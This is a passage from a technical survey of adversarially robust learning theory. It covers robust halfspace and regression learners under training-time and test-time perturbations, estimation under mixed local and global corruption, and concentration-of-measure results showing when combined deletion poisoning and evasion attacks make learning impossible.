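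When there is a margin, the learner can run RERM at radius r₁ + r₂, as in the previous section, but it still needs a fast way to do so. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives a fast method for linear classifiers that works whenever one of them makes no robust errors on the training data. It uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the suitable weights in a region, tests the candidate at the centre, and cuts away the part of the region that the test rules out. The test looks for an allowed perturbation of a training example that the candidate misclassifies, and for the usual kinds of perturbation a simple formula gives the worst one. If R\*(2r₁ + r₂) = 0, some linear classifier makes no robust errors at radius r₁ + r₂ on the perturbed data, so the method applies. On the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough,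 because the robust errors of linear classifiers converge uniformly.

Label errors make the problem much harder. Montasser and colleagues give an efficient robust learner for labels that flip independently at random. But if label errors can follow any pattern and the inputs any distribution, doing even slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable. This holds even with no adversary at test time. An efficient algorithm for this setting must therefore assume something about the inputs. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the clean inputs are Gaussian, with independent coordinates that have mean 0 and variance 1. They allow arbitrary labels, and the perturbed training inputs needn't be Gaussian.

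### How the weights determine the robust loss

A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin labels x by the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. Multiplying the weights w by a positive number doesn't change any label, so we can give w a Euclidean length of 1. If the correct label y is either 1 or −1, the signed margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right.

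If the adversary adds z to x, the signed margin changes by y(w·z). A perturbation of size r₂ can reduce the margin by at most r₂‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights and depends on how we measure perturbations. If every coordinate may move by up to r₂, as in the Gaussian mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If r₂ limits the Euclidean length of z, the adversary moves x straight towards the boundary, and ‖w‖\* is the Euclidean length of w, which is 1.

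The adversary succeeds when this reduction exceeds the signed margin, so

robust loss of w at radius r₂ = Pr[ y(w·x) < r₂‖w‖\* ].

For Gaussian inputs, w·x is a standard normal variable. The inequality holds if the classifier is already wrong on x, or if w·x lies within r₂‖w‖\* of zero. Let e(w) be the ordinary error, and let p(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable lies within t of zero. For small t, p(t) is about 0.8t. The robust loss is then at least the larger of e(w) and p(r₂‖w‖\*), and at most their sum.

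Suppose n = 10,000, each coordinate may move by 0.01, and the classifier is perfect on clean inputs. If all the weight is on one coordinate, the dual norm is 1 and the robust loss is 0.8%. Spreading the weight evenly over 100 coordinates raises the dual norm to 10 and the loss to 8%, and spreading it over all 10,000 raises them to 100 and 68%. A classifier with low robust loss must therefore concentrate its weight on relatively few coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues call such weights sparse, although the small weights needn't be exactly zero. Under Euclidean perturbations, every unit vector has the same dual norm, so sparsity gives no advantage.

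Nothing in an ordinary learning algorithm makes it return sparse weights. Suppose the best classifier uses only the first coordinate, and the learner's weights differ from the best classifier's by a Euclidean distance of about 0.1, spread evenly over the other 9,999 coordinates. The two classifiers disagree on only 3% of inputs, but the dual norm of the weights rises from 1 to 11. At r₂ = 0.01, the learner's robust loss is at least 8.8%, compared with 0.8% for the best classifier.

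### Closing in on the boundary

Let w\* be the linear classifier with the smallest robust loss at radius r₂, and let κ be its dual norm. By the bounds above, R\*(r₂) is of order e(w\*) + κr₂, unless κr₂ is so large that every classifier is within a constant factor of the best. Otherwise, to come within a constant factor of R\*(r₂), the learner needs weights with dual norm at most about κ and distance from w\* of order e(w\*) + κr₂. Weights this close to w\* disagree with it on few Gaussian inputs, because the probability of disagreement is proportional to the angle between the two vectors.

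Awasthi and colleagues find such weights by adapting a 2014 algorithm for noisy labels by Awasthi, Balcan and Long. It minimises the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ),

which is zero if the signed margin is at least τ and grows steadily as the margin falls below that. The hinge loss is convex, so standard methods can minimise it quickly, whereas directly minimising the number of errors is generally intractable. The algorithm goes as follows, with c₁ and c₂ standing for fixed constants:

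1. Start from unit weights w₀ at an angle of less than 90° to w\*, and draw labelled examples from the corrupted distribution P̃.
2. In round k, consider the weights within c₂·2^(−k) + κr₁ of the current guess whose Euclidean length is at most 1 and whose dual norm is at most κ. Among these, find weights with nearly the smallest average hinge loss on the current examples.
3. Rescale them to length 1. This gives the new guess, w_k.
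4. Discard the examples and draw new ones from P̃, keeping only those in the band |w_k·x| ≤ c₁·2^(−k) + κr₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about log(1/ε) rounds, reducing τ in proportion to the width of the band.

The band focuses the search on inputs near the current boundary, because the guess and w\* almost always agree farther away. When they disagree on only about a fraction 2^(−k) of the inputs, most of the disagreements lie in a band that contains a similar fraction. To halve the total disagreement, the next guess only has to agree with w\* on seven-eighths of the band. Minimising the hinge loss achieves this if wrong labels make up a small share of the examples in the band. When the band's probability falls to the order of e(w\*), wrong labels could fill it, so the algorithm stops at an error of that order.

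The term κr₁ accounts for the training-time attack. Moving a training input by r₁ changes w·x by at most κr₁ for any weights the algorithm considers. An example that belongs in the ideal band may therefore appear up to κr₁ outside it, so the band is widened by that amount to include it. With κ = 10 and r₁ = 0.001, the band needs an extra 0.01 on each side. Without the norm constraint, weights spread over 10,000 coordinates would allow a shift of 0.1, and late in the search the examples in the band might overlap little with those that belong there. Sparse weights therefore limit the damage from the training-time attack as well as the test-time one.

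The learner doesn't need to know κ in advance. It can try a small value and keep doubling it.

### What the guarantee requires

Awasthi and colleagues prove that there are constants α and c for which the following holds whenever r₁ ≤ c·r₂. From a number of independent examples from P̃ that is polynomial in n and 1/ε, and in time polynomial in that number, the algorithm finds weights w such that, with probability at least 2/3,

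robust loss of w at radius r₂ ≤ (1+α)·R\*(r₂) + ε.

The condition r₁ ≤ c·r₂ excludes the case where training inputs are perturbed but test inputs are clean. No algorithm can give this guarantee in that case, as in the earlier example of two indistinguishable worlds on the line. More generally, the training-time attack creates uncertainty of order κr₁ about the boundary. The benchmark already includes a term of order κr₂, so this uncertainty is within a constant factor of the benchmark if r₂ is at least comparable to r₁.

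Because of the factor 1+α, the guarantee is informative only when R\*(r₂) is small. Awasthi and colleagues don't compute the factor. If it were 5, a best possible loss of 2% would limit the learner's loss to about 10%, but a best possible loss of 10% would limit it only to 50%, which a classifier that gives every input the same label can match.

The sample bound rules out exponential growth in n, but the proof doesn't specify the degree of the polynomial, so we can't use the bound to calculate how many examples a given problem needs. The examples must also be independent draws from P̃, so the result doesn't cover an adversary that sees the whole sample and coordinates its changes. The proof uses the Gaussian assumption to control the probability of each band and to convert angles between weights into rates of disagreement, but most real data doesn't satisfy this assumption. In images, for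 example, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, show how much harder a sharper guarantee can be to achieve. They allow arbitrary label errors and test-time attacks of bounded Euclidean length, but the training inputs are clean. The inputs may follow any distribution in a family that includes the Gaussian. The learned classifier's ordinary error is at most that of the best linear classifier plus a term of order ε, with no constant factor multiplying the best classifier's error. Moving an input by up to r₂ can change its predicted label for at most a fraction of order r₂ + ε of inputs.

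The usual algorithm for such accuracy fits a polynomial and labels inputs by its sign, but the resulting boundary may pass close to a constant fraction of all inputs. Lange and Vasilyan therefore restrict how often small random perturbations may change the polynomial's label. They then add a smoothing step that flips an input's label if random perturbations would often flip it.

Their method uses about n^(1/ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^200. A lower bound for a broad family of algorithms has nearly the same exponent even without a test-time attack. Accepting a constant factor avoids the need for so many examples. Without attacks, polynomial-time algorithms for Gaussian inputs can bring the factor as close to 1 as desired, so it may be possible to improve the α of Awasthi and colleagues.

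### When the adversary also replaces training examples

Awasthi and colleagues also consider an adversary that moves the training inputs slightly and replaces a fraction η of the training data, much as in malicious noise. A planted example inside the band can do great damage because the band limits only w_k·x. The example can be very long in other directions, so weights only slightly different from w_k can put it far on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss grows with this distance, so a few such examples can outweigh all the others.

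Awasthi and colleagues therefore add an outlier-removal step before each minimisation. This step gives each example in the band a weight between 0 and 1, and it may remove only a limited share of the total weight. The weights must keep the variance in every sparse direction about as small as it would be for clean inputs. Other directions don't matter, because the algorithm searches only classifiers without a large dual norm. Checking all sparse directions exactly is NP-hard, but a known polynomial-time approximation is accurate enough when perturbations are measured coordinate by coordinate or by Euclidean length.

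The guarantee has the same form but also requires η to be at most a constant times e(w\*). If w\* makes no errors on clean inputs, the guarantee therefore allows no corrupted training data. Awasthi and colleagues consider this condition unavoidable even when test inputs are clean. An adversary who replaces a fraction η of the training data can force an error of order η, which exceeds any constant multiple of the benchmark when the benchmark is small enough.

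The formal theorem is narrower than this description. It requires P̃ to be both within r₁ of the clean distribution in W∞ distance and within η of it in total variation distance, so it does not cover planted inputs far from the clean data.

A more recent algorithm drops the Gaussian assumption but protects only against corrupted training data. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) handles nasty noise in the training set when each input coordinate is +1 or −1.

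### Regression and mean estimation

In linear regression, the learner predicts a number y rather than a class. Awasthi and colleagues assume that y is a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus independent noise, and they measure the squared error. The adversary may now perturb y as well as x. It can increase the size of every prediction error by r₂‖(w,1)‖\*, where the 1 accounts for the change in y, so the robust loss is the average of

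( |y − w·x| + r₂‖(w,1)‖\* )².

The learner minimises this average over the corrupted sample with r₁ + r₂ in place of r₂. The objective is convex, so the learner needs no sequence of narrowing bands.

The guarantee has the same form as for classification, again with r₁ ≤ c·r₂ and a polynomial number of examples. Raising the radius from r₂ to 2r₁ + r₂ multiplies each term inside the square by at most (2r₁ + r₂)/r₂, so it multiplies the robust loss by at most ((2r₁ + r₂)/r₂)². With unlimited data, the learner's loss is therefore at most 1.44 times the benchmark if r₁ is a tenth of r₂, and at most nine times the benchmark if the radii are equal. In classification, no such factor exists in general, because the best robust loss can jump from zero to 1/2 between the two radii.

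For mean estimation, the learner outputs a single point w and pays the squared distance to a test point that the adversary has moved by up to r₂ in every coordinate. The clean distribution only needs a finite mean and variance. The estimator minimises the sample average of

‖x − w‖² + 2(r₁ + r₂)·‖x − w‖₁,

where ‖x − w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates.

The sample mean minimises the first term, and the median of each coordinate minimises the second, so the estimate moves from the mean towards the median as the radii grow. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, with a mean of 2 and a median of 0. The estimate is 2 − 0.6(r₁ + r₂) until it reaches the median, when the radii add up to about 3.3.

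Chao and Dobriban showed earlier that the sample mean is optimal when every observation may shift, but their goal was to estimate the centre of the clean distribution. The estimator here must also stay close to test points that the adversary moves away from it. With m examples, the estimator's expected squared distance from the solution for unlimited data is of order n(σ² + (r₁ + r₂)²)/m, where σ² bounds the variance of each coordinate.

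### Small shifts and gross corruption in the same training set

Later work has concentrated on estimation when the training data suffers both global corruption, the arbitrary replacement of a fraction η of the sample, and local corruption, which moves the remaining points by at most ρ on average. Nietert and colleagues assume that the clean distribution has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and they measure the error of their estimate by the Wasserstein-1 distance after projecting both distributions onto any k dimensions. Their polynomial-time algorithm has an error of order

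√(kη) + ρ,

plus a sampling error that vanishes as m grows. The case k = 1 includes estimating the mean, and k = n is the whole distribution. With η = 1% and ρ = 0.05, leaving out constants, the error is 0.15 for k = 1 and 1.05 for k = 100. Only the cost of the replaced points grows with k.

The combination is difficult for algorithms because standard outlier-removal methods rely on the untouched data having a small variance, while the limit on local shifts applies only to their average. The adversary can use the whole budget to move two points so far in opposite directions that the variance of the data becomes enormous.

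However, such extreme shifts must be rare, because at most a fraction η of the points can move farther than ρ/η (5 in this example). An algorithm can treat those points as additional outliers. Nietert and colleagues' algorithm finds the directions in which the variance is too large, randomly removes points that lie far from the mean in those directions, and repeats until the excess variance is small. Its stopping rule contains a constant of 10^10, so the theorem describes how the error scales, not how large it will be on a particular data set.

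For better-behaved data, such as Gaussian samples, an estimator with unlimited computing time can do better than √η. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can match it, which Nietert and colleagues had suspected was impossible. They showed that a family of existing algorithms for data with outliers still works when every point also shifts slightly, and that only one parameter has to change. The table gives the error of their mean estimates for large samples, leaving out constants.

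| Clean distribution | Error | At η = 1%, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η + ρ | 0.15 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | η^(3/4) + ρ | 0.08 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | η·√log(1/η) + ρ | 0.07 |

The two error terms add up. The adversary can use either kind of corruption alone, so no estimator can have error below the larger term, which is at least half their sum. Combining the corruptions therefore makes the problem harder by at most a constant factor, and Pittas and Pensia show that it doesn't require slower algorithms either. This contrasts with the thresholds in the previous section, where a training-time attack and a test-time attack were each harmless alone but together defeated every classifier.

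Pittas and Pensia also allow larger local shifts. They limit the average shift in each direction separately, rather than the average distance points move. Suppose that n = 10,000 and the adversary adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate. Each point then moves a distance of about 1, but the average shift in any one direction is below 0.01. The earlier analysis would use the full distance, making the local term about 100 times as large.

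The local error doesn't always grow in proportion to ρ. Nietert and Goldfeld (2025), in *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps*, estimate a rule for turning one distribution into another while moving its mass as little as possible. When movement is measured by average distance, their error bound is of order √n·η + √n·√ρ, plus a sampling error. The η and ρ terms still add, but reducing ρ a hundredfold reduces the local term only tenfold. They prove that the dependence on √ρ is unavoidable.

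Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, propose a way to clean training data without knowing the variance of the clean distribution. The method discards a fraction η of the sample, chosen to maximize the Wasserstein-1 distance between the remaining points and the full sample. It tends to discard distant outliers first, because removing them changes the distribution most. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so Xu and colleagues use faster approximations. They prove that the exact estimator is optimal when every corrupted point is either far from the clean data or so close that it is hard to tell from a clean one. They also use the method to clean data before training image-generating models.

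### From robust estimates to robust predictors

These methods estimate a mean, a distribution or a transport rule, but a learner still has to turn the estimate into a predictor. Nietert and colleagues do this for losses that change by at most L per unit of distance. They choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over distributions near the estimated one. If the estimated distribution is within τ of the clean one, the predictor's excess loss on clean data is of order L·τ. The two distributions only have to be close on the few projections that the loss depends on, so the learner can avoid much of the difficulty of estimating a distribution in many dimensions.

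Li and colleagues use an algorithm that improves a linear predictor in small steps. Each step uses a robust estimate of one weighted average of the training inputs, rather than of the whole distribution. They prove that the errors in these estimates don't build up over the steps.

Neither result bounds the fraction of inputs on which an adversary can fool the predictor. A convex loss with bounded slope changes little when an input moves slightly, but the robust loss on each input is either 0 or 1. An input that the adversary can't quite move across the decision boundary counts as correct, and a tiny shift of the boundary can turn it into an error. If much of the data lies at that distance from the boundary, even a very accurate estimate of the distribution can lead to a classifier with a high robust loss.

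## When does a double attack make learning impossible at any sample size?

An adversary who deletes a small fraction of the training examples and then makes small changes to the test inputs can make a learner wrong on almost every input, however many examples the learner collects. Diochnos and colleagues proved this under error-region risk, which counts an error when the classifier gets the perturbed input's own label wrong. The result holds even for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs. Deletion alone would cause an error of only about η. The test-time attack can raise that error to nearly 100% because of concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

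### Concentration of measure

A string of 1,000 random bits contains 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. About 1% of strings have at most 463 ones, and about 99% have at most 537. An attacker who can flip up to 74 bits can therefore turn about 99% of strings into one of the 1% that have at most 463 ones.

Among sets with a probability of 1%, those of the form "at most k ones" are the hardest to reach because, by a classical isoperimetric inequality, they grow the least when we add every string within a given number of flips. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this to bound the robustness of every classifier on n uniformly random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an adversary with about 1.17√n flips can make it wrong on half of them, and one with about 2.34√n flips can make it wrong on 99%. Reaching 99% takes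 flipping about 7.4% of the bits when n is 1,000, but only 0.2% when n is a million.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the exact shape of the slowest-growing sets doesn't matter, as long as every set with probability at least 1/2 has almost all inputs within a short distance s. Suppose the classifier's error region E has probability p, and every set with probability at least 1/2 has more than a fraction 1−p of the inputs within s of it. If at least half of the inputs were farther than s from E, they would form such a set, and the inputs within s of it would have to include a point of E, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs lie within s of E. Since these also form a set with probability at least 1/2, almost all inputs lie within 2s of E.

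Many standard spaces are concentrated in this way, including Gaussian inputs with Euclidean distance and the uniform distribution on a sphere or a cube. Another large family consists of inputs with n independent coordinates, where distance is the number of coordinates changed. There, the fraction of inputs more than s changes away from a set of probability p is at most

e^(−s²/n) / p.

The adversary therefore needs at most √(n·ln(1/(pβ))) changes to reach all but a fraction β of the inputs. The probability p appears only inside a logarithm, so making the error region much rarer does little to protect the learner. With a million coordinates and β = 1%, about 3,000 changes are enough when p is 1%, and about 4,300 when p is one in a million.

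### The sample size needed against evasion alone

Under error-region risk, a learner that identifies the true concept exactly is safe from any perturbation. If its hypothesis is only close to the true concept, there is an error region, and in a concentrated space the adversary can move almost any input into it. Diochnos and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed.

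The theorem requires the class to contain pairs of concepts that disagree on regions with probabilities down to about 2^(−n). Linear classifiers satisfy this because we can tilt the boundary by as little as we like. So do monotone conjunctions, which label a string positive when every bit on some list is 1. Under uniform inputs, adding a k-th bit to a list of k−1 changes the labels of only a 2^(−k) fraction of strings.

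Suppose a learner has m examples, and two concepts disagree on a region whose probability is between 1/(200m) and 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, no training example falls in this region, so the learner receives the same data whichever concept is true. At each point in the region, its classifier is wrong under one of the two concepts, so under at least one concept it is wrong on at least half of the region. This gives an ordinary error of at least 1/(400m). For at least one of the concepts, this happens with probability above 49%.

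If the coordinates are independent, an adversary who may change r₂ of them can reach the error region from all but a fraction 400m·e^(−r₂²/n) of inputs. To keep the adversarial risk below 99%, the learner therefore needs more than

e^(r₂²/n) / 40,000

examples. If the adversary may flip 5% of the bits, this comes to about 1.8 million examples for n = 10,000 and about 10^17 for n = 20,000.

For concentrated spaces in general, Diochnos and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the number of examples that is exponential in r₂²/n, with distances scaled so that a typical input has length about n. A learner that can withstand every sublinear budget, meaning every r₂ that grows more slowly than n, therefore needs exponentially many examples in n. Suppose instead that 2^(γn) examples were enough, for some γ that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The adversary could use a budget of γ^(1/3)·n, which is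 still sublinear, and the learner would then need a number of examples exponential in γ^(2/3)·n, which exceeds 2^(γn) for large n.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, by which linear classifiers need only a number of examples proportional to n, because that theorem guarantees error close to R\*(r₂) under corrupted-input risk. When the adversary can carry most inputs across the true boundary, R\*(r₂) is close to 1/2 for balanced classes, so the learner can meet the guarantee by doing little better than guessing. Under error-region risk, the target is still zero in this case.

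### Deleting the examples that would settle the matter

When only the test inputs are attacked, the learner may be able to overcome the attack by collecting more data, because it eventually sees examples that distinguish the candidate concepts. A poisoner can prevent this by picking two concepts that disagree on a region whose probability is between η/2 and η, and deleting every training example in that region. On average, this removes at most a fraction η of the sample. The remaining data are the same under both concepts, so the learner's error is at least η/4 under one of them, whatever the sample size m. The evasion attacker then needs a budget of order √(n·log(1/η)) to raise the adversarial risk to 99%.

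All three parts of the full theorem hold for concentrated spaces and classes with sufficiently close pairs of concepts, even if the learner is allowed to be wrong on up to 90% of perturbed inputs and has to succeed only 51% of the time.

| Attack | Budget at test time | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion alone | Every sublinear budget | Exponentially many in n |
| Evasion alone | √n times a power of log n | More than any polynomial in n |
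| Deletion of a fraction η, then evasion | About √(n·log n) | No number is enough |

In the last row, η can be one over any fixed power of n. The theorem states a budget of order √n for that row, but the proof needs the extra logarithmic factor unless η stays constant as n grows.

For a million independent fair bits and η = 0.1%, the explicit bound gives about 3,600 flips, or 0.4% of the bits. Even η = n^(−10) requires only about 12,000 flips, but a poisoner with a budget that small couldn't delete a single example from any real data set. Deletion makes a difference only when the sample is large enough to contain examples from the disputed region. At ordinary sample sizes the learner would have none, and evasion alone would cause the damage.

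In the classical impossibility results for malicious and nasty noise, the adversary must corrupt a constant fraction of the data to cause a constant error, whereas here η can shrink as n grows. The class may also be easy to learn when only the training data is attacked. For instance, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* gives an efficient learner for linear classifiers on uniform bits, even though the hybrid attack makes learning impossible in that setting.

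Diochnos and colleagues also consider learners that answer at random. A coin toss is right half the time wherever the adversary moves the input, so the lower bound on the risk drops from about 99% to just under 1/2. For some classes, hard concepts are common. If the inputs are Gaussian and the true linear classifier is chosen uniformly at random, any given learner fails on at least half of the possible choices.

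Concentration can help a poisoner in another way, because a training set of m independent examples is a point in a space with m independent coordinates. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to attack any deterministic learner that has a small chance of producing a bad classifier from clean data. If that chance is 1% and m is a million, a poisoner can raise it to 99% by replacing about 3,000 examples with other correctly labelled ones. This doesn't rule out learning, because if a learner's chance of failure falls exponentially with m, the bound guarantees that the attack succeeds only when the number of replacements is proportional to m.

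### An example with 1,000 bits

Suppose each input consists of 1,000 fair random bits, and the learner knows that the true concept is either "bits 1 to 9 are all 1" (the short rule) or "bits 1 to 10 are all 1" (the long rule). The two rules disagree only when bits 1 to 9 are all 1 and bit 10 is 0, which happens for 1 input in 1,024. One such example shows which rule is true. A clean sample of m examples contains none with probability (1 − 1/1,024)^m, which falls to 1% at about 4,700 examples. With more examples than that, the learner almost certainly knows the concept exactly, and a test-time attack alone can't cause any errors under error-region risk.

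The poisoner deletes every example that the two rules label differently, about 5 in a sample of 4,700 or 980 in a sample of a million. A learner that knows the distribution will notice the gap in a large sample, but the gap appears under both rules, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them. If the test inputs are clean, choosing the wrong rule gives an error of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

If the adversary can also perturb the test inputs, it sets bits 1 to 9 to 1 and bit 10 to 0. Each of these ten bits needs flipping half the time, so the adversary makes five flips on average and at most ten. The table gives the adversarial risk of a learner that chose the wrong rule.

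| Flips allowed | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 7 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 100% |

The last row agrees with a general result on monotone conjunctions in the 2018 paper by Diochnos and colleagues. If the learner's conjunction differs from the true one, the adversary can make it fail on every input by flipping one more bit in each than the shorter conjunction contains.

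The standard algorithm for learning monotone conjunctions starts with all the bits and drops each one that is 0 in some positive example. After the deletion, bit 10 is 1 in every positive example, so the algorithm keeps it and, given enough data, returns the long rule. If the short rule is true, flipping ten bits per input is enough to make the rule it returns always wrong.

A learner that hedges between the two rules still has a risk of at least 1/2 under one of them. It could, for example, label a disputed input positive only if most of the other 990 bits are 1, which makes it wrong on about half of the disputed inputs under either rule. The bound holds for every classifier and follows from the triangle inequality that Gourdeau and colleagues proved for error-region risk. If two concepts disagree at a point within reach of an input, any classifier is wrong at that point under one of them,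 so its risks under the two concepts add up to at least the risk of one concept measured against the other. With ten flips, the short rule has a risk of 1 when measured against the long one, so a classifier's risks under the two rules add up to at least 1.

Concentration of measure lets the adversary raise the risk from 1/2 to about 99% against any classifier that assigns fixed labels. Under one of the rules, such a classifier is wrong on at least half of the disputed inputs. The adversary can move any input into the disputed region with ten flips, and about 37 more flips among the other 990 bits bring 99% of inputs to a point where the classifier is wrong. The total is 47 flips, less than 5% of the bits. A classifier can keep its risk down to 1/2 only by labeling each disputed input with a fresh coin toss.

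### How few flips are enough?

The general theorem needs a budget of at least about √n, but the example uses only ten flips out of 1,000. Diochnos and colleagues asked exactly how large a perturbation must be for evasion alone to make the required number of examples grow faster than any polynomial. Gourdeau and colleagues found that this threshold is of order log n for monotone conjunctions on uniform bits, so polynomially many examples are enough if r₂ is at most a constant times log n, but not if it grows faster than log n.

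The threshold comes from the length of the conjunction. A conjunction of k bits is positive on a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs. A typical input has zeros at about half of these bits, so the adversary needs about k/2 flips to make it positive. If k is well below 2r₂, positive examples are common enough for the learner to identify the conjunction exactly. If k is well above 2r₂, the adversary can rarely make an input positive, so it hardly matters which long conjunction the learner picks. Learning is hardest when k is about 2r₂, because only about one example in 4^r₂ is positive, but the adversary can make about half of all inputs positive. The learner then needs roughly 4^r₂ examples, which is n² when r₂ = log₂ n.

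Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) made the lower bound explicit in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*. For example, when r₂ is at least 6, a learner needs at least 2^(1.7·r₂) examples. The proof compares two conjunctions, each on its own list of 2r₂ bits. With r₂ = 10, each conjunction uses 20 bits and is positive on about one input in a million. A sample of 131,000 examples then has a 78% chance of being entirely negative under both conjunctions. Yet for at least about half of all inputs, ten flips can make one conjunction positive while the other stays negative.

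For moderate budgets, this bound is much stronger than the general one from concentration. With 10,000 bits and 100 flips, r₂²/n is only 1, so the general bound is useless, whereas 2^(1.7·r₂) is about 10^51. The stronger bound covers fewer classes, but it also applies to any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

The positive result extends to k-decision lists, which are chains of "if, then, else" rules whose conditions each involve at most k bits. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, for every fixed k, these are learnable from polynomially many examples when r₂ is log n. The result holds for any input distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. But the proof gives a polynomial of very high degree, with an exponent of order 16,000 on 1/ε when k = 2 and the inputs are uniform.

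A budget of log n test-time bit flips is no longer safe if the adversary can also delete training examples. This follows from the 2018 result on conjunctions and the triangle inequality, although neither paper states it. Let k be log₂(1/η), rounded up, and compare the concepts "bits 1 to k−1 are all 1" and "bits 1 to k are all 1". The poisoner can hide the difference by deleting at most a fraction η of the examples on average, and k flips can turn any input into one on which the two concepts disagree. Every learner then has a risk of at least 1/2 under one of the two concepts, at any sample size. The attack takes seven flips when η is 1% and 20 when η is one in a million, however long the input is. When η = 1/n, it takes about log₂ n flips. If the adversary had the same flip budget but could not poison the training data, conjunctions would still be learnable from polynomially many examples.

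At some budgets, the two attacks together do little harm. On uniform bits, each string is within one flip of n + 1 strings, counting itself, so an adversary with one flip can multiply the learner's ordinary error by at most n + 1. Once the sample is large, a learner that fits all the examples left after deletion has an ordinary error of about η or less. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.001%, its adversarial risk is then at most about 1%. With two flips, the factor is about 500,000, and the same guarantee requires η to be about 2 in 100 million.

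The learner could also defend itself by asking for missing labels. In the 1,000-bit example, the label of one disputed input reveals the true rule. This works even if the learner may only ask about inputs one bit flip away from a training example, since it can, for instance, flip bit 10 of a positive example. To prevent this, the poisoner would have to delete every example within one flip of the disputed region, which is about 1.1% of the sample instead of 0.1%.

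Such local questions are less useful when the learner doesn't know which two concepts to compare. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), the same group proved that learning conjunctions on uniform bits against evasion alone still takes at least 2^r₂ examples and 2^(r₂−1) local questions. Gourdeau's *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also studies a more powerful question, where the learner asks whether its classifier is correct everywhere within some distance of a training example and gets a counterexample if it isn't. Many classes become learnable under every distribution if that distance equals r₂, but if it is smaller, monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them cannot be learned without assumptions about the distribution.

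### Where evasion alone already makes learning impossible

Diochnos and colleagues remark that evasion attacks alone make linear classifiers with real-valued weights impossible to learn at any sample size, so this impossibility does not depend on also attacking the training data.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the learner's boundary is slightly tilted from the true one. The learner's classifier is wrong in the thin wedge between the two boundaries. With a smaller tilt, fewer inputs fall in the wedge, but it still runs along the true boundary. An adversary who can move an input to the true boundary can put it in the wedge by stopping slightly short or going slightly past. In any dimension n, 99% of inputs lie within 2.6 of the true boundary, while a typical input has length about √n, or 32 for n = 1,000. An adversary with a budget of 2.6 can therefore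 make the classifier fail on nearly every input, however small the tilt.

No finite sample is sure to remove the tilt completely. Outputting something other than a linear classifier doesn't help either, because for any sample size there are two linear classifiers too similar for the learner to tell apart, and by the triangle inequality its risk under one of them is close to 1/2 or higher.

Diochnos and colleagues regard this version as unrealistic because computers store weights with finite precision, which leaves only finitely many linear classifiers. A learner can identify the right one from enough clean data, although it may need exponentially many examples. An attacker who can also delete training examples can prevent this at any sample size. The combination of attacks therefore matters for finite classes, such as conjunctions or linear classifiers with rounded weights, where evasion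 alone increases the number of examples needed but does not make learning impossible.

Gourdeau limits the precision of the adversary instead. A perturbed input counts as an error only if the classifier disagrees with the true concept throughout a small ball around it. A sufficiently thin wedge cannot contain such a ball, so a slight tilt causes no errors. Gourdeau proves that a learner then needs only finitely many of the more powerful local questions. Without such questions, a poisoner could still keep the wedge too thick. It can hide a tilt of about πη radians by deleting a fraction η of the examples, so the outcome depends on how η compares with the adversary's precision.

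Without assumptions about the distribution, even discrete classes become unlearnable when only the test inputs are attacked. In the simplest example by Gourdeau and colleagues, the label equals either the first or the second bit of the input, and the two bits always agree in the data. No sample can show which bit determines the label, and either choice gives zero error on clean inputs. But an attacker can make the bits differ by flipping one of them, so every classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 under attack for one of the two concepts, even with infinite data.

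They show that almost every class of functions on strings of bits has this difficulty. If a learner must work for every distribution and the adversary may flip a single bit, the only classes learnable from polynomially many examples contain either one function or two that disagree on every input. The hybrid theorem matters because it applies to fixed, well-behaved distributions, where these constructions cannot be used.

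### What changes under corrupted-input risk?

In both the 1,000-bit example and the general theorem, the adversary may alter an input in a way that changes its true label, and the classifier must then predict the new label. Corrupted-input risk instead compares the prediction with the original label. Diochnos and colleagues left open whether similar results hold for corrupted-input risk.

In the 1,000-bit example, a classifier that always answers "negative" needs no training data and has a corrupted-input risk of at most 0.2% at every radius. It is wrong only on inputs that were positive before the attack, which are at most 1 in 512, and no perturbation can change its answer. The true rule does much worse, because ten flips can change its answer on every input. Gourdeau proves that on uniform bits "always negative" has a lower corrupted-input risk than any true monotone conjunction as soon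 as the adversary may flip one bit. Deleting training examples therefore can't harm this learner, but its risk is low only because positive inputs are rare.

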